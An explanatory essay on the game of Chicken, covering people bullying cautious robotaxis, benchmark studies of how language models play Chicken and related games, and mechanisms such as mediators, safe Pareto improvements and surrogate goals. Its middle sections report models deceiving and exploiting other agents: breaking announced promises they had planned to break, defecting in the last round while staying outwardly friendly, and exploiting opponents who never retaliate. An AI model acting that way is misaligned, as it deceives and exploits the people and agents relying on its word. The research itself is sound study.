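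Robotaxi passengers have seen people exploit the cars' caution. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one complained that the car "keeps letting others go", and another that other drivers dare to cut in front of it. Some people go further and trap the car by standing close to it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. The car drove off only when he had wandered far enough away. These accounts don't show how often such incidents happen.

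Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that pedestrians, cyclists and delivery drivers will learn from one another until city traffic comes to a standstill. So far, the traffic measurements show somewhat smaller gaps between cars, and nothing close to gridlock.

### Robotaxis that yield less

Waymo has made its cars less passive. *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, June 2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, December 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior Waymo manager, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said the cars had to be more assertive for Waymo to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. His explanation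 concerns traffic flow, so it doesn't show that bullying prompted the change.

An assertive car can win more encounters without being willing to crash. If it moves off promptly, it occupies the space before anyone else, and the other person has to decide whether to give way. This is close to Schelling's advice to commit first. But if the car would still brake at the last moment, its commitment is partly a bluff, and people who learn this can refuse to yield. Waymo's cars all run similar software, so what people learn from one applies to the rest.

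Some of the new behaviour broke traffic law. The 2025 electrive article *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* lists illegal U-turns, fast acceleration at crosswalks and failures to stop completely at stop signs. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that a newspaper columnist filmed more than a dozen Waymos in a week driving past as he tried to use a crosswalk. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian is going to cross. A car may therefore stop for a bold pedestrian but not for one who hesitates.

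Overall, the cars have a good safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared Waymos with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. That figure doesn't directly measure near misses, and a CNN investigation described in Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. An overall crash rate also can't show whether assertiveness made the cars more dangerous, or whether it stopped anyone from exploiting them.

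### Penalties that a car can use

Pedestrians avoid stepping in front of human drivers because the drivers might not stop. By the calculation above, a self-driving car could deter them in the same way if it failed to brake about once in 500 encounters. A company could not defend such a rule, even if it deterred almost everyone, because some people enter the road without weighing the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes a nine-year-old who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked hard but still hit the child, who escaped serious injury. A car following that rule might not have braked, and the child would not have known about the danger.

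In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) model a car and a pedestrian repeatedly choosing to go fast or slow as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks, but there is always a small chance that neither will. Soni and Fox suggest that the penalty when neither slows down could be gentler than a collision, since people also dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

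They tried this with 27 pedestrians, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best if they considered ending up in the same spot as the vehicle no worse than losing three seconds. That might reflect mild discomfort, as Soni and Fox propose, or trust in the operator on board, who could cut the power. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the operator deliberately and would otherwise have been less aggressive. They were taking advantage of a safeguard they expected to work, which is the original problem on a small scale. On a real street, approaching people closely would also leave less room for error.

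Delay is safer, and it worked on the virtual bridge. But a car can delay another driver only where it can physically block the way, and it cannot delay a pedestrian who has already crossed. A fleet could punish someone at their next meeting only if it recognised them. Delaying someone would also hold up the car's passengers and everyone queuing behind it. Honking wastes less time and can help people understand why a car is behaving as it is, but they can learn to ignore it if nothing ever follows.

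Self-driving cars could report offenders to the police instead of punishing them on the road. Waymo's cameras already record people who attack the cars, and in the virtual-reality study a police officer's presence more than halved the chance of crossing. Reports deter people only if they are likely enough to have consequences. In the payoff example, crossing safely is worth 2 points more than waiting. If one crossing in 100 led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 200 points, or 200 times what a pedestrian loses by waiting. There must also be an offence to report, and California has been decriminalising jaywalking. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) found demographic disparities in how police there enforced the law. Automated reports could make these disparities worse if police acted on them just as selectively. Reporting someone is easier to justify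 if they trap a car or attack its passengers than if they make it wait a few seconds.

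## What language models do in Chicken

Language models are given no rule for Chicken, unlike self-driving cars, which give way because their makers built in a safety rule. A model's choice depends on its training and on how the prompt describes the situation. In single rounds, most leading models swerve when they know nothing about the other player, but many go straight once they learn that the other player will swerve. Models that do both are acting as a responsive agent would, so they should also give way to a bully, although this is an inference from single rounds and from other games.

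### How GT-HarmBench scores a pair of choices

GT-HarmBench provides the most detailed evidence on Chicken. It has 1,535 scenarios covering six games, and 379 of them are Chicken scenarios. Cobben and colleagues started with about 1,600 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the entries in which several parties' choices affect one another and matched each with every game that might fit. It then wrote a scenario for each match, assigned payoffs between −10 and 10, and graded the result for realism and fit with the intended game. About 98% of the Chicken scenarios passed. Two people also sorted 30 of the finished scenarios by game and agreed on 26.

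Each scenario has two versions, one from each player's point of view. In one scenario, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister chooses between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The stories describe the outcomes in words, not numbers. The researchers gave both versions to the same model separately and scored the two choices as a pair. A pair succeeded if it produced the highest possible total payoff.

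By this measure, the 15 models succeeded in 77% of the Chicken scenarios on average, compared with 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in Chicken, at 92%, and Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, did worst, at 36%. The newest models in the test date from December 2025.

A success rate doesn't show whether both players swerved or one gave way to the other. The table separates these outcomes for seven of the models, using other measures that Cobben and colleagues report.

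| Model | Both swerved | One swerved | Crash or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 13% | 10% |

Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 54% of the time, although both copies swerved in only 40% of scenarios. The success rate is higher because a one-sided concession also counts as a success when it ties with mutual swerving for the highest total. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate is lower than its rate of mutual swerving because in a few scenarios a one-sided concession alone gives the highest total.

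These results depend on the exact payoffs that GPT-5.1 chose. When Cobben and colleagues randomly varied the payoffs but kept their order, the best outcome changed in 67% of cases in Chicken and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ranking of the models across all six games hardly changed, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how well any of them handles Chicken.

### Why a high score can mean an easy target

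In a single round, a retaliator and a player who would always yield to a bully both swerve, because neither has seen an attack yet. They therefore receive the same reward in the test.

A bully also gains by attacking a model that swerves without knowing anything about its opponent. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest score in Chicken, swerved in about 97.5% of its individual choices. With the standard payoffs, a bully would average 3.44 against an opponent that swerved this often, compared with 2.96 for a player who always swerved. Against Qwen3 8B, both would average about 2.1, so bullying would have little or no advantage.

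Cobben and colleagues also paired different models with each other by recombining choices they had already collected, which was possible because no model had known whom it was facing. The average success rate fell by only 0.9 points in Chicken, compared with 12.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some individual models' rates in Chicken changed much more. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8.2 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast's rose by 10.4 and Qwen3 8B's by 19. These gains come partly from cautious partners giving way, since an aggressive model then crashes less often and the test often counts the partner's concession as a success.

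The models in GT-HarmBench only recommended an action to a decision-maker, so they might behave differently as independent agents. In *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 11 models and 50 people played 24 games directly, both with and without conversation beforehand. But its version of Chicken also lasts only one round, so players can't respond to an attack.

### Caution rather than kindness

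A model might swerve because it cares about the other player or because it wants to avoid a crash. The difference matters against a bully, since a player who only wants to avoid crashes has no reason to resist. One way to tell the two motives apart is to present the game without its story, as Cobben and colleagues did when they gave 14 of the models only a table of payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. The next table shows how often pairs of choices produced the highest combined payoff.

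| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, story | Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs only | Chicken, story | Chicken, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 0% | 66% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 54% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 0% | 71% | 24% |
| Average of 14 models | 50% | 3% | 77% | 79% |

When the models saw only payoffs, without a story, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared. Attacking is the dominant strategy in that game, and most models chose it. In Chicken, average cooperation hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became far more cautious. Swerving protects both players, so even a selfish model would swerve if it was trying to avoid a crash. Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour in both games fits that explanation, at least when it sees only payoffs. The written reasoning of four models also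 suggests this, since they mentioned preventing a catastrophe more often in Chicken than in any other game.

Adding payoffs to a story has a different effect from removing the story. When the researchers kept the stories and added the payoffs, the average success rate across Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma combined fell by 10.6 points. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and some other models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Testing a model with one kind of prompt may therefore tell a developer little about how it will behave with another.

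### When the other side promises to swerve

The clearest sign that models take advantage of a yielding opponent comes from an attempt to make them cooperate. Cobben and colleagues added one of five arrangements to every scenario and tested six models:

- a message in which the other side stated what it intended to do,
- a binding contract that committed the other side to an action,
- private advice from a trusted mediator,
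- a penalty if the model did not take a specified action, and
- a payment if it did.

In nearly every Chicken scenario, the action in question was swerving. Every arrangement raised the average success rate across all six games. The mediator raised it most, by 31 points, and contracts raised it least, by 3.

In Chicken, however, messages and contracts made crashes more common. Both sides went straight in 6% of cases without either, 26% with messages, and 38% with contracts. The models had learned that the other side would swerve, and the best response to a swerve is to go straight. Contracts assured them of this more convincingly than messages did.

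The crashes are partly a product of the experiment. Each copy was assured that the other would swerve, but neither was bound to do so. Under a real contract, the side that had signed would have swerved and the other would have won, which would have avoided the crash but rewarded bullying. A promise to swerve only if the other side does would not create the same temptation to drive straight.

The other three arrangements influence the model's own choice without specifying what the other side will do. The penalty for going straight applies to both sides, and under the standard payoffs, a penalty of more than half a point would make swerving the better choice whatever the other side did. The mediator in the experiment recommended the action that was best for the pair, so its success shows that models will follow good advice, but not whether a model would obey a mediator who asked it to yield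 while the other side went straight.

The experiment also does not show how models respond when the other side has committed to going straight. Models that go straight when the other side promises to swerve are adapting to what they expect it to do, so they may well adapt to a bully too, by swerving. A model could still refuse to swerve out of fairness or to protect its reputation, and only a direct test could show whether it would.

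### Choosing a model means choosing a strategy

Even closely related models can play Chicken in opposite ways. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) paired ten open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with one another and had each pair play 300 one-round games. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 went straight in 96% of its games, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never went straight.

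On a scale from 0 to 100, the stubborn version scored 69.6, compared with 87.5 for the smaller version and 87.3 for the larger one. If 0 stands for a crash and 100 for a one-sided win, the stubborn version's opponents must have swerved about 70% of the time. With the standard payoffs, always going straight against such opponents would earn 2.75, more than the 2.55 from always swerving. But the two versions that never went straight scored much higher than the stubborn one, so a crash in this game must have been far worse than yielding.

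This result depends on the mixture of opponents. The stubborn version of Granite is the better choice against an opponent that always swerves, but a version that yields is better against the stubborn one. The models could not adapt to their opponents because each saw only the current round.

### Attacks and forgiveness in repeated games

Research on repeated play has produced more detailed results for the Prisoner's Dilemma than for Chicken. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, some repeated for up to 20 rounds. The opponents included other models and simple programs, such as one that always attacks. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both attacked. If only one attacked, the attacker earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0.

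Across games of this kind, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in GT-HarmBench, GPT-5 Nano succeeded in 85% of Chicken games when it saw only the payoffs, so its low cooperation rate doesn't mean it would be a bully in Chicken. It appears to attack when attacking is the dominant strategy and to hold back when a crash would hurt it.

How a model reacts to an attack is more informative. In one of Affonso's examples, the opponent attacked twice in a row after four rounds of mutual cooperation, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated again in the next round. This could restore cooperation if the attacks were mistakes, but an opponent who attacked deliberately would have good reason to continue. In Chicken, a bully would get 3.5 points in every round that the model kept cooperating.

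Older models could be much less forgiving. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 switched permanently to attacking after a single bad experience. A player that did this in Chicken would be a retaliator that never forgives.

Some models stop cooperating in the last round, when their opponent can no longer punish them. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Xie and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and attacked in the tenth. Kimi's messages stayed friendly throughout, but its private reasoning became steadily more selfish. Chicken offers the same opportunity, because a player who goes straight against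 a swerving opponent in the last round gains half a point and can't be punished for it.

A model may also exploit an opponent earlier if it concludes that the opponent will never retaliate. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a small reasoning model from DeepSeek played a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma of undisclosed length. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each type of opponent and its probability of attacking. In one game against a program that always cooperated, the model identified its opponent's type in round 14, and its probability of attacking then rose sharply. This is only one example, but the same reasoning would apply to Chicken, where a player that always swerves gives its opponent no reason to hold back.

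Upgrading an agent to a newer model could change how it deals with others, even if nobody intends it to. Among the OpenAI models that Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but was 48.4% for the larger and newer GPT-5.4. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

### Broken promises

Agents that can talk may announce one action and then take another. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, the agents made a private plan, announced an action one after another, and then chose what to do. The announcements were not binding, so they were more like the messages in the Granada experiment than like throwing away the steering wheel.

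None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its promises in one game but broke them 61.9% of the time in another. GPT-5.2 broke its promises between 15.3% and 96.7% of the time, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken promises, the agents had usually planned the deception, judging by the private plans they wrote.

Agents that trusted such announcements could score poorly. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each person to order an expensive meal. When four Claude agents announced that they would order cheap meals, a single Llama agent tended to order one too, but the Claude agents then ordered expensive ones. Llama averaged 0.02 points per round and the Claude agents 2.62. Among GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82 and the others 2.37. Llama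 did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the announcements. The gap persisted through all ten rounds, although the agents saw one another's actual choices after each round and rated how much they trusted each other.

Llama's mistake was to believe promises of cooperation in a kind of game where it would have earned more by ordering an expensive meal itself. In Chicken, by contrast, yielding to a bully is the best response, so a player who yields has less reason to change than Llama did.

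Two of the other games are closer to Chicken. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice, and each would rather leave it to someone else. In the El Farol game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them turn up. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in these games, payoffs differed much less than in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama agents playing among themselves broke 98.6% of their announcements in the El Farol game, so they had little reason to rely on what the others announced.

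GPT-5.2's behaviour in the Volunteer's Dilemma most resembles the reaction to a promised swerve in GT-HarmBench. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. The agents had planned only 4.5% of these breaks in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to leave volunteering to others who had already shown they were willing to do it. If every agent in the group reasons this way, nobody volunteers and they all lose.

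## Rules for sharing that do not rest on threats

The GPT-5.2 agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma could have drawn lots to choose a single volunteer. Two drivers in Chicken can likewise decide who yields by tossing a coin that both can see. Each then has an equal chance of going first, and neither has to threaten the other.

### A coin and a mediator

Suppose A goes straight and B swerves if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Each driver earns 3.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, for an average of 2.5. This is better than the 2.25 they average in the mixed equilibrium because the drivers never crash.

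A rule that lets a coin flip decide which driver swerves and which goes straight needs no enforcement. Either result favors one driver, but both are equilibria, so neither driver can gain by departing from the rule alone.

Two programs without a trusted shared coin can simulate one. Each picks 0 or 1, and they reveal their numbers at the same moment. Program A goes straight if the numbers match, and program B goes straight if they differ. As long as one program picks at random, the result is fair however the other picks.

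The mathematician Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, showed that private advice can do better than a public coin. Suppose a mediator draws one of three cards with equal probability. One card has both drivers swerve, and each of the others has a different driver go straight while the other swerves. The mediator tells each driver only that driver's own part. If both obey, each averages (3 + 3.5 + 1.5)/3, or about 2.67. To see whether they will obey, consider what each piece of advice reveals:

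- A driver told to go straight knows that the other must swerve, and earns 3.5 by obeying and 3 by disobeying.
- A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying earns (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25 on average, and disobeying earns (3.5 + 1)/2 = 2.25.

Neither driver can gain by disobeying the advice. It must stay private, because a driver who knew that both were going to swerve would go straight instead.

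The tie at 2.25 means the mediator can't use the mutual-swerving card more than a third of the time. At 30%, obeying becomes strictly better, and each driver averages 2.65. A worse crash raises this limit. With a crash payoff of −100, the mediator can have both drivers swerve about 99% of the time, for an average of about 2.995 each.

### Taking turns

Drivers who meet repeatedly can instead take turns going straight. Each averages 2.5, the same as with a coin, and they need a coin only to decide who goes straight first. Going first is a small advantage if players care more about earlier rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the driver who goes first averages 2.55 and the other 2.45.

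Mutual swerving would earn each driver 3 points per round, but only the prospect of retaliation sustains it. Turn-taking needs no threats because each round is already an equilibrium on its own. Under the standard payoffs, turn-taking earns each driver half a point less per round, on average, than mutual swerving. There is no such loss in games where a one-sided concession gives the pair the same total as mutual swerving, as in the ShapeLLM experiment.

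Turn-taking is also robust to mistakes. If the schedule depends on the round number and not on the opponent's last move, a driver who makes the wrong move causes one crash or one double swerve, and both drivers return to the schedule in the next round.

### When the other driver refuses

A bully can ignore the coin and never swerve. If the other driver keeps following the coin, they crash half the time, and the bully averages 2.25, less than the 2.5 it would get by following the coin too. But a driver who sees that the bully never yields can do better by always swerving, and then the bully gets 3.5. An agent that follows a sharing rule therefore needs a *fallback*, a policy for opponents who refuse the rule.

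If the agent yields to such an opponent with probability *y*, the opponent earns 1 + 2.5*y*, which is more than 2.5 when *y* is above 60%. The table compares four fallbacks against an opponent who always goes straight.

| The agent's fallback | Opponent earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Yield 60% of the time | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Keep following the coin | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Always go straight | 1 | 1 |

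When an opponent refuses to share, the agent loses the least in that encounter by yielding, but always yielding rewards refusal. Every other fallback lowers the agent's payoff to remove that reward, and the agent gains nothing from this if the opponent never changes its behavior.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar dilemma in a research agenda published in April 2026. Two AI systems could each demand 60% of a resource and promise to back down if they discover that their demands are incompatible. But each may decide not to make that promise because it worries that the other would foresee it and demand more.

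### Agents with different ideas of fairness

An opponent might also refuse a rule because it considers a different one fair. This is unlikely with the standard payoffs, where mutual swerving gives the highest total, the highest payoff for the worse-off player and equal shares. When the players' payoffs differ, these three standards of fairness can favor different outcomes.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with two people choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose different concerts, both get 0. If they both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If they both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Three reasonable principles recommend three different outcomes:

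- Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4.
- Stravinsky is better for the worse-off person, who gets 2 instead of 1.
- A fair coin between the two gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. The mathematician John Nash proposed this criterion for bargaining.

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where designers separately train their agents to follow conflicting principles. They studied it in a repeated version of the concert game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games in which players collect coins on a grid. The original coin game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, has one obvious way to cooperate. In their new version, the players earn the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one player benefits more. A more equal arrangement lets the player who benefits less take some coins alone without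 punishment.

They used two learning methods, LOLA (the shaping rule described earlier) and a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. The second learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. It cooperates by maximising a chosen welfare function, such as the players' total payoff or a measure that also penalises inequality, and punishes an opponent that departs from this plan.

Agents that had trained together generally cooperated. In tests by Stastny and colleagues, agents that had trained separately still typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original coin game. In the new coin game and the concert game, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. The tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt at fairness for an attack and punished it. In the concert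 game they didn't punish each other, but they had no way to resolve the disagreement.

The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions and starts by following one of them. If the opponent seems to be following another function on the agent's list, the agent picks again at random from that list. It punishes only behaviour that none of the listed functions would justify. In the concert game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

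However, an opponent can exploit this flexibility by accepting only its favourite principle. Suppose the first person's agent prefers the higher total and the second person's prefers equality. The average payoffs below list the first person's payoff first and leave out the rounds the agents spend reaching agreement.

| | Second agent accepts both | Second agent insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
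| **First agent accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on the higher total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs have the same order as in Chicken for both players. Each does best by insisting while the other is flexible, and both do worst if both insist. Accepting a range of norms prevents many accidental conflicts, but designers still have a reason to make their own agent the inflexible one.

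### Making the crash less harmful

Even when a fair rule is obvious, a player may not want it. A driver who thinks she will win 60% of the time and yield the rest expects 2.7 points on average, so she would turn down a coin toss worth 2.5. Both drivers can be this confident at once. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that players have a reason to claim such confidence even when they lack it, because the claim supports their demand that the other side yield.

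A *safe Pareto improvement* changes a game so that every player does at least as well as before, however the original game would have turned out. This avoids the question of who should win. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets an expert representative decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

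The countries could instead tell their representatives to claim the desert or give it up without raising an army. If both claim it, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1. But the countries tell their representatives to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, so the representatives face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. In the mixed equilibrium, where each country would have sent an army a quarter of the time, this change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

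The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would encourage the other to invade.

The same method works in Chicken if the drivers have some alternative to crashing. Suppose the owners of two self-driving cars hire a referee who can stop both cars just before a collision. The owners lose some time, but each gets 2 points instead of the 1 point they would get from a crash. The owners tell their cars to keep treating this outcome as a crash worth 1 point.

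| How the cars would have played | Owners' payoffs without the referee | Owners' payoffs with the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3 each | 3 each |
| One bullies the other | 3.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| Each tosses a coin privately | 2.25 each | 2.5 each |
| Both go straight | 1 each | 2 each |

No owner does worse in any row. But if the cars knew that both going straight was really worth 2 to each owner, going straight would become their dominant strategy. It would earn 2 instead of 1.5 against a car that went straight, and 3.5 instead of 3 against one that swerved. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both owners would get 2 every time.

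The second row shows the method's main limitation. It makes conflict cheaper but leaves a successful bully exactly as successful as before.

### When players can't change what their agents want

The referee adds an outcome that the original game did not contain, and the owners can change how their cars value it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who must judge outcomes by their real payoffs, so the new game must preserve the structure of the old one in those payoffs. Their results imply that Chicken with the standard payoffs has no such improvement, even if the drivers can pay each other.

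An extra option can help even if nobody would normally choose it. In one of their examples, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this alone. But if both commit in advance to using this option in some cases and sharing the 8 points, they can move every payoff halfway towards 5. Each player's payoff then rises from −9 to −2 in a crash and from 3 to 4 when both swerve. When only one swerves, that player's payoff rises from 1 to 3, while the winner still gets 5.

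They also suggest bringing in an outside investor. With the standard payoffs, the scheme would work like this:

- The drivers commit to swerving on the road, which always gives them 6 points in total.
- Each secretly writes down "swerve" or "straight", and they divide the points as if they had driven that way.
- Any points left over go to an investor who has bought the right to them in advance. This is 4 points if both wrote "straight", 1 if only one did and none if neither did.

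An investor who expects the mixed equilibrium should pay up to 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points for this right. If the drivers split that price, each averages 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, the same as if both had swerved. A driver who would have won the original game still finishes two points ahead. The scheme works only if money can compensate for the payoffs and the drivers make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by committing to write "straight" more often.

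To see how often such methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments greatly increased the share of games with a safe Pareto improvement. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift gains from one player to the other.

### Would each side agree?

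Each player may have reason to reject a change that would benefit everyone if everyone adopted it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem with programs that read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first assistant's owner gets 3 from an early slot and 1 from a late one, and the other owner's payoffs are the reverse. A third slot gives each owner 1. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

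DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is a program that *renegotiates*. It keeps its original demand, but if both programs can renegotiate and their demands would lead to a bad outcome, each proposes a replacement that is better for both. If the proposals match, the programs adopt that replacement. Here they could meet in the third slot. The researchers prove that each player is willing to use such a program if certain that opponents won't punish them for it.

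The programs could still disagree about the replacement, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable replacements and choose from those in both sets. They show that, under further assumptions about what players believe, this guarantees each player at least their lowest payoff among the Pareto efficient outcomes. In Chicken with the standard payoffs, that payoff is 1.5, so a driver would do no worse if the programs failed to agree than by yielding.

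This guarantee tempts drivers to go straight, because a driver who can count on getting 1.5 when both go straight has nothing to lose by doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni leads this research, acknowledges in its 2026 agenda that the 2024 algorithm invites exploitation by offering its fallback unconditionally. The group proposes offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it. It expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally. Each program would also need to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, which is harder than checking what it did.

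An agent might also raise its demands before it meets anyone, because it expects the safety measure to make conflict do less harm. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource from every opponent, including those who refuse to renegotiate, even though it would have demanded only 50% from them if it had known they would refuse. The safety measure has then made the agent more aggressive, even though its demands don't depend on whether a particular opponent agrees to renegotiate. Researchers disagree about whether agents need to rule this out.

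Oesterheld himself raises a separate objection. A safe Pareto improvement is better than letting representatives play the original game, but players may have other choices. In Chicken, an owner who can commit a car to any instruction might prefer to tell it to always go straight. That owner would compare the improvement with the 3.5 points a successful bully gets, and might see no reason to accept it.

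A player may also promise to accept the harmless outcome and then attack. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers improvements that rely on promises whose breach the other side can observe afterwards. Observing a breach requires less than reading an opponent's code, but the victim may discover it only after a crash.

### Surrogate goals

One player can sometimes make threats less harmful without the other's agreement. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent leaves a market. Bob can make the agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld proposed this method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias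 Baumann named it a *surrogate goal* in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

If the agent cares equally about both threats, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original kind of threat, but the agent would then bargain differently with rivals who don't know about the surrogate goal. The two threats must also be about equally hard for the rival to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that a surrogate threat that is easier to carry out weakens Bob's bargaining position. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each threat is to the one making it.

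In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand to produce a set of 101. Each scenario has an ordinary threat and a threat to burn the same amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

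A prompt that only explained the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning a model on suitable responses worked best, and a three-step procedure came close. The model first checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat and, if so, rewrites that threat as an ordinary one. It then responds in a fresh copy of the conversation that contains only the rewritten version, where nothing indicates that the original threat was harmless.

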